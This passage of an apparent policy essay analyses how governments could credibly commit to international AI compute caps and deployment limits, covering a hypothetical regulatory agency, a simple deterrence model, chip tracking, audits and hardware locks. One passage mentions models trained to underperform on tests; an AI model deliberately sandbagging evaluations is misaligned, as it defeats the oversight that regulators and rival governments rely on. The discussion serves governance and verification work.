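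An AI agency that inspected classified training runs would also have to be secretive, like the review court. It could tell foreigners little more than that it had checked and that any violation had been dealt with. They couldn't tell from its statements whether it was thorough or just obeying the government, so they would depend on a second body with access to the files. In the American case, the president disabled that second body 17 months before the Supreme Court ruling that caused the outcry, without changing the review court's rules.

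The president can secretly add to the purposes for which bulk collection is allowed, and the drafters of an AI agreement should avoid giving governments a similar power. A compute cap with a list of exempt purposes would be worth little if the government could extend the list without telling anyone.

Much else about the EU–US agreement does not transfer to rivals. Europeans could rely on their own courts, and the American government appeared in one of them to defend its institutions. Schrems was a student when he began the case that ended Safe Harbour, but no citizen could take a US–China compute cap to a court that both governments obey. Europe also has a fallback on its own territory, where its regulators supervise the exporters who use the standard contracts. A government that doubts a rival's AI agency can't regulate the rival's developers instead.

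The biggest difference between the data agreement and an AI agreement is the harm that follows if trust proves misplaced. If American oversight of personal data decays, Europeans lose privacy gradually, and the EU can stop the transfers later, so it can wait. A government that would fall behind militarily if an AI agreement were breached has much less time, and in the earlier toy calculation it could accept far less risk of a breach. When Klingvall spoke in November, the Commission had been assessing the American ruling for 143 days, which is longer than the 116-day training run in the earlier example of a compute cap.

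## Applying the model to limits on compute and deployment

To reassure a rival, an AI agency would have to be harder to override than the American agencies behind the EU–US data agreement, or its government would have to be less tempted to override it. The agency in this section is hypothetical, and so are its numbers unless they come from a cited source.

### What the agency would do

Suppose a country has promised a rival that no developer on its territory will use more than 10²⁷ operations in one training run or release a model that fails an agreed test. The legislature creates an agency with fixed terms, its own budget and a mandate to enforce these two limits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes most of the steps that follow.

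The agency would begin with a register of large computing sites. Anyone who owns more than a set number of AI chips would have to report where they are, how many there are and who rents them. To check the reports, auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be working on an undeclared run, but the auditors would learn only that it is busy.

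A developer applies for a licence before starting a large run. The licensing threshold would sit below the cap, for example at 10²⁶ operations, so that the agency knows about any run that might grow past the cap. The application contains a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear power stations need. The agency must refuse any run above the cap and uses its judgement on the rest, as regulators do before they approve a rocket launch.

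During the run, the agency compares the site's usage reports with the licence and suspends the run if it exceeds what the licence allows. The agency then tests the finished model before the developer may release it or use it widely in-house. If the model fails, the agency can demand further tests, stronger safeguards or more training, or it can refuse release. To enforce refusals, Belfield suggests letting only compliant developers buy large numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce.

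The agency also publishes every licence, refusal and suspension, with the size of the run and the reasons for the decision. Developers would dislike this because they usually keep the size of their runs secret from competitors. But if the list shows 14 licensed runs in a year, the largest at 8 × 10²⁶ operations, a rival country's analysts can ask whether those runs account for the chips they believe the agency's country has. The agency would also list any government order to grant or reopen a licence.

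### A cap that goes out of date

Belfield assumed that growth in computing power would continue to drive AI progress, and accepted that the case for compute limits would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly. This has partly happened. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress. Anthropic now recommends a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers.

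Lowering the threshold makes the register much harder to keep. In the earlier example, a hundred thousand good chips needed 116 days to perform 10²⁷ operations. They need about 28 hours to perform 10²⁵, and a thousand chips could finish that smaller run in 116 days. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more compute, since the company's statement covered only "most" of its models.

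Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, expected any fixed threshold to go out of date. They still preferred compute to tests as the main trigger, because regulators can count it before a model exists, whereas tests miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for. They proposed a panel of experts that would lower the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its threshold without full approval by the European Parliament.

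A rival can easily check a cap that never changes, but such a cap gradually stops limiting anything. An agency that is free to revise the cap could loosen it under political pressure and call the change technical. That risk would be smaller if the agency could lower the cap by itself but only the legislature could raise it, after public notice.

The agency could instead limit how developers divide their computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every computing job by purpose, so that auditors can see how much compute goes into making models more capable and how much into serving customers. They think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, a developer with a million chips could hide 60,000 of them, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 19 days.

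### When a government would keep its pledge

Let G be what a government gains by breaking its pledge instead of keeping it. Let c be the cost of overriding the agency, d the chance that the other side detects the breach, and P the harm that the other side's response would do. The government keeps its pledge while

G ≤ c + dP

The term c is the override cost from Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*. The term dP is the deterrence that would exist without any agency, and P includes the loss of the rival's future restraint.

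If G = 10, d = 0.5 and P = 8, the expected response is worth 4, which is too little to protect the pledge on its own. The pledge holds if c, the cost of overriding the agency, is at least 6. The table shows how this minimum changes with the other numbers.

| Situation | G | d | P | Smallest c that protects the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Public release of a model that failed its tests | 10 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
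| Training run at a hidden site | 10 | 0.1 | 8 | 9.2 |
| Government believes a lead would be decisive | 100 | 0.5 | 8 | 96 |
| The same, with certain detection | 100 | 1 | 8 | 92 |

An agency of modest strength could protect a pledge about public releases, because everyone sees a release. Deterring a hidden training run takes the strongest agency, and the override cost is also least reliable in that case. A government that trains a model at an unregistered site never has to overrule anyone, so it incurs the override cost c only if the agency, or someone inside the project, finds out and objects. If the chance of that is one in two, c would have to be 18.4 to deter the government as well as a certain cost of 9.2.

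The rival can only estimate c. In the earlier calculation, a government that would lose 50 by being left behind could join a limit only if the chance of a breach was below about 4 percent, so it would have to be at least 96 percent sure that c is large enough. Nobody could reasonably be that sure about an agency in its first year, with no record of refusing anyone.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan develops a fuller model in which two countries pause AI development and pay to monitor each other, with no domestic agency. In the paper's illustrative example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other side misses, and 1.0 from one that the other side discovers in time and answers. In the terms used here, G is 0.7 and P is 2.2, so a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter a secret advance without any agency.

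This changes as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a country that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up with a rival that has not advanced. In Gan's example, where compute doubles every six months, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. With the same monitoring, the chance of timely detection falls to about 17 percent, and dP falls to 0.37. To make up the difference, an agency would need an override cost of about 0.33, nearly half the gain from cheating. A new agency would therefore have some time to build a reputation before the agreement depended on it.

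### When a lead looks decisive

A G of 100 represents a government that believes a lead in AI would let it permanently impose its will on its rivals. It is hard to imagine a government losing 96 by overriding any domestic institution, on a scale where an ordinary advantage is worth 10. The losses from a failed vote in the legislature, a defeat in court or a run of resignations would all be far smaller.

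The override cost may also shrink just as the gain from overriding grows. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related promise, that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. It describes a "power shift" problem, in which costs that restrain a government today look small once AI has made that government far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the United States. Other countries would also have little leverage over a government that no longer needed them.

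Patell and Guest are more hopeful if nobody is sure that a decisive lead is possible, and many experts doubt that it is. Suppose a government thinks a lead has a one in ten chance of being worth 100, and otherwise expects it to be worth 10. G is then 19, and an override cost of 15 would be enough, which is still two and a half times what the worked example required.

Since c is so hard to raise, drafters of an agreement would probably do better to reduce G. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a well-designed agreement based on verification would make it harder for a defector to build a large lead, and so reduce the value of defecting. Patell and Guest suggest something like a deposit, in which a country keeps many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction, uses them remotely, and loses them if it breaks the agreement. That would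 add to the cost of a breach without relying on the domestic agency.

Governments may also overestimate how much a lead is worth. In one version of Gan's scenario, the follower cheats throughout a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader, which has paused. But the leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A government that expected this outcome would estimate a much lower G, unless it thought it could use its temporary lead before the other side recovered.

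### Four differences from a central bank

*The Three-Condition Anchor*, an unsigned essay on subsidies for chip factories, argues that central banks are credible because they have an agreed numerical target, a policy they can reverse, and millions of scattered counterparties. It argues that chip subsidies have none of these features. An AI agency also largely lacks them.

The agency's biggest disadvantage is that the gain from a breach can be large and hard to reverse. In the earlier inflation example, breaking the promise gained the government only 1.33, which lasted until the next wage round. A central bank that cuts interest rates too far can raise them again next month. But a trained model is a file that its owner can copy, and reinstating the agency's head a year later would not take it away or erase what engineers learned while building it. The agency can correct an overly strict decision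 by granting in June a licence it refused in March, but it cannot undo a licence granted by mistake once the model has been trained.

AI safety also lacks a public measure of success like the inflation rate. A year without an AI disaster may reflect good regulation or good luck. The numbers developers have proposed measure capability, not safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that this could inform shared safety standards.

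Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures in response and offered to collaborate. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, warned that a limit based on perplexity would be easy to game and would miss much of what makes a model capable. Perplexity leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so developers would do more of that. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z and so scored badly at predicting ordinary text. They would still support a perplexity limit as one rule among several.

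Central banks also benefit from broad agreement that prices should be stable. Some agreement about AI is emerging. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked developers to agree on limits to AI's abilities, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

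Having tools to slow AI is much less controversial than deciding when to use them. The president who would have to respect an American agency's refusals has said that whoever wins with AI wins. American policymakers have also not settled what a regulator should do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes an OpenAI blueprint, a White House order on AI innovation and security, and a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives, which all appeared within about a week in early June 2026. Tucker would insulate an agency only if its goal has wide support and outsiders can monitor it. An AI agency would struggle to meet either condition today.

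The audience is different too. A worker negotiating wages only wants to predict inflation correctly and is too small to bargain with the central bank, but a rival government can bargain, retaliate and cheat. It also benefits when the other country's agency is too strict, so it has reason to complain about laxity whether or not it sees any. At home, the agency would deal with perhaps five to ten large developers. That is a manageable number, but each developer would negotiate with the agency directly and know its staff, which increases the risk of capture.

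Better measures may be developed, and a serious accident could quickly produce agreement on the goal, but neither would do much to change what a government thinks it could gain from a lead in AI. The record of central banks therefore gives some guidance on how an AI agency should work in ordinary years, but it is a poor guide to whether the agency would survive an AI race.

### Limits that depend on what a rival does

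A central bank can keep inflation low whatever other countries do, but a compute cap between rivals would almost certainly be conditional, binding each side only while the other keeps its promise. Each government would then need to be able to lift its cap if the other cheated, which it could not do if its agency were bound to a fixed limit.

The same inequality applies to the rival, whose P depends on what this government can do in response, so a firmer promise by this government can weaken the rival's. Suppose the rival also faces G = 10, d = 0.5 and P = 8. This government hands its cap to an agency that must enforce it whatever happens abroad, and the rival sees only an even chance that politicians could get the cap lifted in time. The rival's expected P falls from 8 to 4, so the loss from overriding its own agency must be 8 instead of 6 to keep its promise credible.

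Delay alone can considerably shorten the time an agreement remains workable. In Gan's example, an agreement to pause remains workable for 18.9 months if each country can restart its programme as soon as it discovers a breach. A one-month delay shortens that to 14.8 months, and a two-month delay shortens it to 10.9. An agency that must hold two months of hearings before it lifts a cap would therefore shorten the workable period by eight months.

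Deterring a breach also requires that the leader be willing to respond to one. Gan reran the model with the much higher risks of catastrophe that the underlying scenario assigns to a race. At those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, even after catching its rival cheating. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research done during the pause has made a race less deadly. Until then, no amount of monitoring deters a breach.

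Governments understand that a firm commitment limits their freedom. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) notes that the stronger a commitment is, the more a government loses by abandoning it, and gives this as a key reason policymakers hold back from strong commitments. A government worried about a rival would probably choose a weak agency for the same reason.

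Drafters could avoid some of this by writing the condition into the agency's mandate. The law would keep the cap in place until a published trigger occurred, such as joint inspectors confirming a run above the limit or the rival refusing them entry for 14 days. The agency would then have to raise the cap to the level the rival had reached, and lower it again if the rival returned to compliance. This would make the threat more believable, because the rival would know in advance what would follow a breach and nobody would have to persuade a hesitant president.

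Triggers work badly when the evidence is poor. Suppose the rival cheats in 2 percent of years, monitoring catches half of those breaches, and it raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the years when the rival is honest. Only about one alarm in six is real, so an agency that lifted the cap at every alarm would usually wreck the agreement over a false one. The agency should therefore respond to an alarm only by demanding an inspection, and change the cap only if inspectors confirm the breach or the rival turns them away. However, some of the best evidence will come from spies, and an agency that has to publish its reasons may be unable to use it.

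The other solution is to leave withdrawal to politicians and have the agency certify the facts. It would report which training runs had taken place at home, how large they were, and what it could establish about the rival. Ministers could leave the agreement only after publishing the agency's findings. Voters would keep control over a decision that could affect national survival, and the threat to withdraw would stay credible. But c would be lower, because ministers would not have to overrule the agency to leave. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits.

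A government can still suffer for ignoring a certifier if others can react at once. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility publishes forecasts and has no power over the budget. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the office. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, interest rates on government debt jumped, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation the following month. The tax cuts caused most of the alarm, but many investors also took the missing forecast as a bad sign.

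Combining the two seems better than either alone. The agency would lift its cap only in response to a foreign breach, never for domestic reasons such as lobbying by a developer or a close election. A government that wanted to escape the cap could invent such a breach, so the agency or a joint body with the rival would have to certify that one had occurred.

### What the agency could still add

The case for an agency is strongest when the gain from a breach is ordinary, closer to 10 than to 100. Much of the agency's value would then come from delay. If the law requires 90 days' public notice before anyone raises the cap for a domestic reason, and the rival can restart its own programme within two months, a government that leaves openly gets almost no head start. The delay therefore lowers G as well as raising c. The notice period would not apply after a confirmed foreign breach, so the government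 could still respond quickly. The delay would not help against a secret run.

Publicity would help because voters who do not mind a broken promise to an adversary may still object to a minister ordering the release of a model that failed its safety tests. The opposition, the press and foreign embassies would learn of the order the same day from the agency's public list. Ministers would also find it harder to present the order as a technical adjustment if the agency had already listed its reasons for refusing.

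The agency's records would become more useful as it accumulated years of run sizes, chip counts and test results, collected by the same staff using the same methods. A foreign inspector could compare them with a site's electricity use and ask why the site had drawn far more than its licensed runs needed. Falsifying years of consistent records would take the cooperation of many engineers, any of whom might talk, whereas a government can lie in a single declaration with the help of a few officials. The experts who revise the threshold would also need these records.

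An agency that outlasts a change of government addresses what Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem, in which a country's leaders or their aims change after it has made a promise. Whoever wins the election faces the same override cost. With c at 6 and dP at 4, a rival does not need to know whether the next government will put the gain from a breach at 5 or at 9, because it would keep the pledge in either case. Without the agency, it would break the pledge at both values. A government that put the gain at 11 would break the pledge even with the agency.

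## What a foreign government can check for itself

As with central banks, an agency's independence reassures outsiders only if they can observe it. A sham agency and a genuine one may open with the same fixed terms for officials and separate budget, so a cautious rival will trust neither much at first.

A rival government can check a country's computing hardware more easily than its ministers' private conversations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into confirming that a country's declared computing is what its government claims, and confirming that the country has no undeclared computing large enough to matter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty methods for this kind of work and finds that those a treaty would need most are generally the least developed.

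### Finding the data centres and the chips

A site with a hundred thousand AI chips draws well over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Its owner cannot easily hide the power lines, and infrared cameras can detect the waste heat. But a foreign government cannot tell AI training from a weather simulation by power use alone, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often this method would raise false alarms. Hiding would also be much easier under a cap as low as 10²⁵ operations, since a run of that size would need only a thousand chips drawing one or two megawatts, which is unremarkable for a factory.

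Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many small sites. Few companies can make advanced chips. Belfield counted one to three firms at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods under nuclear export controls. A registry could number every chip and record each owner until the chip is destroyed.

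Such a registry would miss chips bought before it began, and smugglers would try to remove others with false paperwork. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, that many chips working together could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in 26 days. They are probably scattered among many buyers, but a determined government could gather them.

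A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a challenge, the chip signs the challenge with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. A smuggler who delays the reply only makes the chip look further away. To make it look closer, they would have to extract the key and put it in a device near the server.

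Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and two colleagues compared five ways of locating exported chips. They found that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to secure advanced chips by one of several such methods. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In mid-November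 2026 Congress was considering adding the bill to the annual defence act. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's on-site audits need only be "periodic", which could give a cheat time to move things before the auditors arrive.

The bill would help the US government find American chips abroad, but it would not help China count the chips in Virginia, which China would need to do to trust an American cap.

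### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can audit computing time much as accountants audit money. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its operator can document 70 million of them, the missing 2 million could have performed at most about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Even if the same gap recurred every month for a year, the site could not have exceeded a cap of 10²⁷ operations, but two such months would be enough to exceed a cap of 10²⁵.

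The documents could be false, so inspectors would repeat some of the work. During training, the developer would regularly save a snapshot of the model and give the inspectors its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents. The inspectors would later choose random intervals between snapshots, rerun the training from the start of each, and check whether the result matches the next snapshot. If 5 percent of the intervals were false, checking 60 would give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could design code or data to pass these checks, and that researchers still need to develop ways of detecting this. The rerun would also need a computer that both sides trust not to leak the model.

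Inspectors who cannot see the code can guess what kind of computing a site is doing from its power use and network traffic. One classifier identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on operators trying to fool them.

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it and a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry enough data to answer users' questions in text, but too little to train a large model efficiently with other groups. This needs only minor changes to existing technology. However, startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) over ordinary internet connections across continents. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with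 the largest training runs. If they can, slow links will do little to prevent those runs.

A counter on the chip itself would give the most direct measurement. Nvidia's H100 chip has one, but Nvidia designed it for finding faults, and an owner can access it through the chip's built-in software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor would issue a signed receipt for the operations used to compute each intermediate result. The receipts from thousands of chips could prove that a run stayed below the cap without revealing the run's size. If anyone opened the case, the device would wipe its keys.

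A state laboratory could probably defeat one such device, though Ansari doubts it could afford to do so thousands of times. The more serious danger is that a government plants a flaw in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip in the production run.

### Inspections, and how ready each method is

On-site inspectors could soon start counting chips, installing cameras, reading electricity meters and interviewing staff. Whistleblower programmes are also ready, though Baker and colleagues note that their value depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. Access is the main obstacle to inspections, because data centres hold military and commercial secrets. Inspections also take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits.

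The table gives Ansari's ratings for an easier and a harder form of each method. A method is "ready" if a working system or prototype exists, "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research, "needs research" if it lacks a working prototype, and "speculative" if it is only a concept.

| Method | Easier form | Harder form |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Ready | Short-notice visits plus constant monitoring for deception: not yet feasible |
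| Power monitoring | Ready for spotting large sites | Near-term for identifying AI work |
| Classifying the type of work | Ready where operators cooperate | Near-term where they try to deceive |
| Chip tracking | Ready for analysing trade data | Near-term for a full registry |
| Timed signals | Near-term in software | Needs research for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | Needs research | Needs research |
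| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Needs research |
| Licences for large runs | Ready as a reporting duty | Needs research if the chip enforces them |

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term because they think physical access can often make up for missing technology. The two views mostly differ over what governments would let foreigners see. Harack and colleagues assumed that a treaty might have to cover the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies, where inspectors are least likely to get free access.

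Delay could weaken chip-based verification. Ansari cites an estimate that building verification into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of those chips into use would take another four years. The approach depends on a few companies continuing to make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari thinks their dominance could decline between about 2032 and 2036. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and better algorithms have already undermined the assumption that chips will always be a chokepoint.

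### Whether the model in use is the one that passed

To check a deployment pledge, a foreign tester has to examine a model without being able to copy it, and the developer must not see the test questions in advance, or it could train the model to pass them. Some recent chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have inspected and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. According to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of exchange. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to keep out American or Chinese intelligence agencies. For state secrets, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

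The chip could compute a hash of the model during the test. If the machines that serve the public later report the same hash, they are running the same file. Developers often update their models, though, and every change produces a new hash, so an agreement would have to specify which changes require a new test. An unchanged file can also become more capable if the developer lets it use more computing time on each answer. Designing tests that work on a model that its developer has trained to underperform is, according to Petrie and colleagues, a very difficult open problem.

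Internal use is the hardest part to check. Scher and Thiergart note that overseeing deployment requires knowing about every running copy of a model. They suggest securing the model's file so that it cannot leave one data centre, which inspectors would monitor closely. Petrie and colleagues propose sealed chips that could log every transfer of the file and prevent it from running on unapproved machines, but these chips do not exist yet.

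Drafters would also have to define internal use, because a developer has to run a model to test it. They might allow a set number of chip-hours for testing before approval. Small amounts of use would still be hard to detect from outside. Baker and colleagues considered only thousands of chips working for several months, so their analysis doesn't cover a developer that gives a new model to its own engineers on a few hundred chips. A domestic agency with staff inside the company would be much more likely to notice.

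### Auditing the agency

Foreign inspectors and a domestic agency could therefore divide the work. The agency would have permanent access to developers' offices, licence applications and records of internal use. The inspectors would see totals, hashes and a random sample of cases, and take some of their own measurements. Nuclear safeguards work roughly like this. Most countries without nuclear weapons must keep their own accounts of nuclear material, and international inspectors check those accounts against what they measure on site.

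Hashes would also make it possible to detect changes to the agency's past records. Each month the agency could send the foreign government a hash of every record it had made, which would reveal nothing about the contents. If a later government took over the agency and rewrote an old licence, the licence would no longer match its hash when inspectors asked to see it. Hashes would not expose a record that was false from the start, so inspectors would have to compare some records with their own power readings. Hashes also would not cover sites that the agency was forbidden to enter, especially military ones.

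An audit could also help foreigners tell a genuine agency from a sham one, if they looked at the right evidence. Suppose a rival thinks an agency is equally likely to be genuine or a sham. It also assumes that a country with a genuine agency never breaks its cap, while a country with a sham agency has a one-in-five chance of breaking it each year. After five years of verified compliance, the rival should be 75 percent confident that the agency is genuine. It would take 15 such years to pass the 96 percent confidence that a government with a lot to lose would need, according to the earlier calculation.

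Refusals are much stronger evidence. If a genuine agency refuses an improper request from a minister nine times out of ten, and a sham agency refuses one time out of ten, one refusal raises the rival's estimate that the agency is genuine from 50 to 90 percent, and a second raises it to 99. Auditors should therefore ask to see refusals that went against the interests of the government or a major developer. Refusals of small companies that nobody in power cared about would prove little and would be easy to stage.

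### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes an international system of such audits. An international AI organisation would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. Each country would license and supervise its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the country's rules and enforcement met a common standard. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop exporting AI chips to them. The proposal draws on international standards against money laundering and on audits of national aviation authorities.

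The proposal covers civilian AI only. Harack (2024) defends this choice in the slides *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* on the grounds that civilian AI appeared to be ahead. Harack also warns of a regulatory race to the bottom, which certification would discourage because a country with lax regulation would lose some of its trade.

Later proposals kept the idea but changed the incentive or the auditor. Belfield proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to monitor domestic regulators. Only countries it had certified could import advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty requiring audits of models, security and governance above a compute threshold, overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes. Each institute would then need to be independent both when supervising companies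 at home and when judging other countries, because one that took orders from its ministry could be too lenient with an ally.

No such organisation exists, and the 21 governments' joint statement of September 2026 asked UN members only to consider creating one.

Certification would probably work best on countries that import their AI and chips. If the United States failed certification, its partners would have to give up American AI products, and the European Commission's response over personal data suggests that they would hesitate. For the two leading AI powers, a certificate would mostly provide information, which could still be useful if the certifier published its findings and each rival could decide for itself how to respond.

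### Why inspection would not replace the agency

If foreign governments could check compliance for themselves, there is a reasonable case for relying on verification alone, regardless of who runs the domestic regulator. Petrie and colleagues built a simple model, with no domestic agency, in which a country that breaks an agreement starts a race for dominance. They found the agreement stable if early detection holds the cheating country's chance of winning to 75 percent or less, an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and winning is not much more than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. If losing is worth nothing, cheating at those limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times as much as complying, so a government has almost nothing to gain from it.

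But the result depends on how much the government of the day values winning. If a new president thinks dominance would be worth three times the existing balance, cheating is worth about twice as much as complying, even though inspectors can detect it as well as before. Guaranteed detection lowers the override cost that an agency needs, but not to zero in the earlier worked example.

Inspection also continues only while the host government allows it. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Other governments knew at once from the expulsion that something was wrong, but they could not stop what followed. A domestic agency legally required to admit foreign inspectors could make such an expulsion slower and more public in a country whose courts and legislature can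 resist the government, but it would have made no difference in North Korea.

If a rival could detect a breach within days and catch up within weeks, it would have little need to predict what the other government will do next year, so the agency would add little. The agency becomes more valuable the longer it would take the rival to catch up.

### Whether hardware locks could cover the future

Hardware could also restrict what a government can do in the future. The owner of the sealed chips could set a rule, such as a limit on training runs, that even the owner could not remove for a fixed period, and could prove to others that the rule was in force. Petrie and colleagues suggest that two countries take turns locking small batches of chips, so that neither has to commit everything first. Each would renew its locks well before they expired, so a missed renewal would give the other country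 some warning.

Chips could instead need a new licence every few months. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence lapses falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. When President Trump removed most members of the American privacy oversight board, data kept flowing from Europe. But if an AI agency held the key that signs the licences, a purge that left nobody to sign would stop large training runs. A president could still appoint someone willing to sign, unless the chips also required a foreign government's signature. Ansari rates such shared control as speculative because nobody has built a prototype.

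Petrie and colleagues concede that a country able to make chips could leave an agreement gradually by making unlocked ones. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's example, a government that stopped locking its new chips would have as much unlocked computing power as locked within six months, and three times as much within a year. Locks would constrain a country that imports all its chips far more than they would constrain the United States or China.

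A lock that nobody can open would also slow a government's response when its rival cheats. With three-month locks, the government might have to wait up to three months, longer than the delays that shortened the pause in Gan's model. Shorter locks would reduce the wait but would reassure the rival for less time.

Political resistance to location tracking and remote shutdown in chips is already strong. In July 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips had both features, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Nvidia also campaigns against kill switches. Even supporters of the Chip Security Act stress that it would not require kill switches, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the clause that rules out that interpretation.

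## Military programmes and emergency powers

A chip lock that a rival government helps to control would conflict with American policy on military AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or block the AI systems American forces depend on. A civilian AI agency would probably have no authority over those systems. A government can therefore bypass such an agency without amending its statute, either by doing the work where the agency has no authority or by using another power to settle a question the agency would normally decide.

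### Where civilian regulators stop

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors. It has no say over the reactors in navy submarines and almost none over the plants that make nuclear weapons, which the Energy Department both owns and regulates. In June 1989 FBI agents raided the department's plutonium plant at Rocky Flats, near Denver, over suspected environmental crimes. The contractor that ran the plant later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. By then Congress had set up a separate safety board for the weapons plants, but the board can only recommend changes.

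A president can also move the boundary of an agency's authority. In May 2025, Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to speed up its licensing. The same day, he ordered the army to have a reactor running at an American base by September 2028 and told the Energy Department to approve some privately built test reactors itself, which gave their developers an alternative to the commission.

Nuclear treaties make a similar distinction between civil and military programmes. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civil power stations. In the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, international inspectors can inspect only civilian sites that the government has offered.

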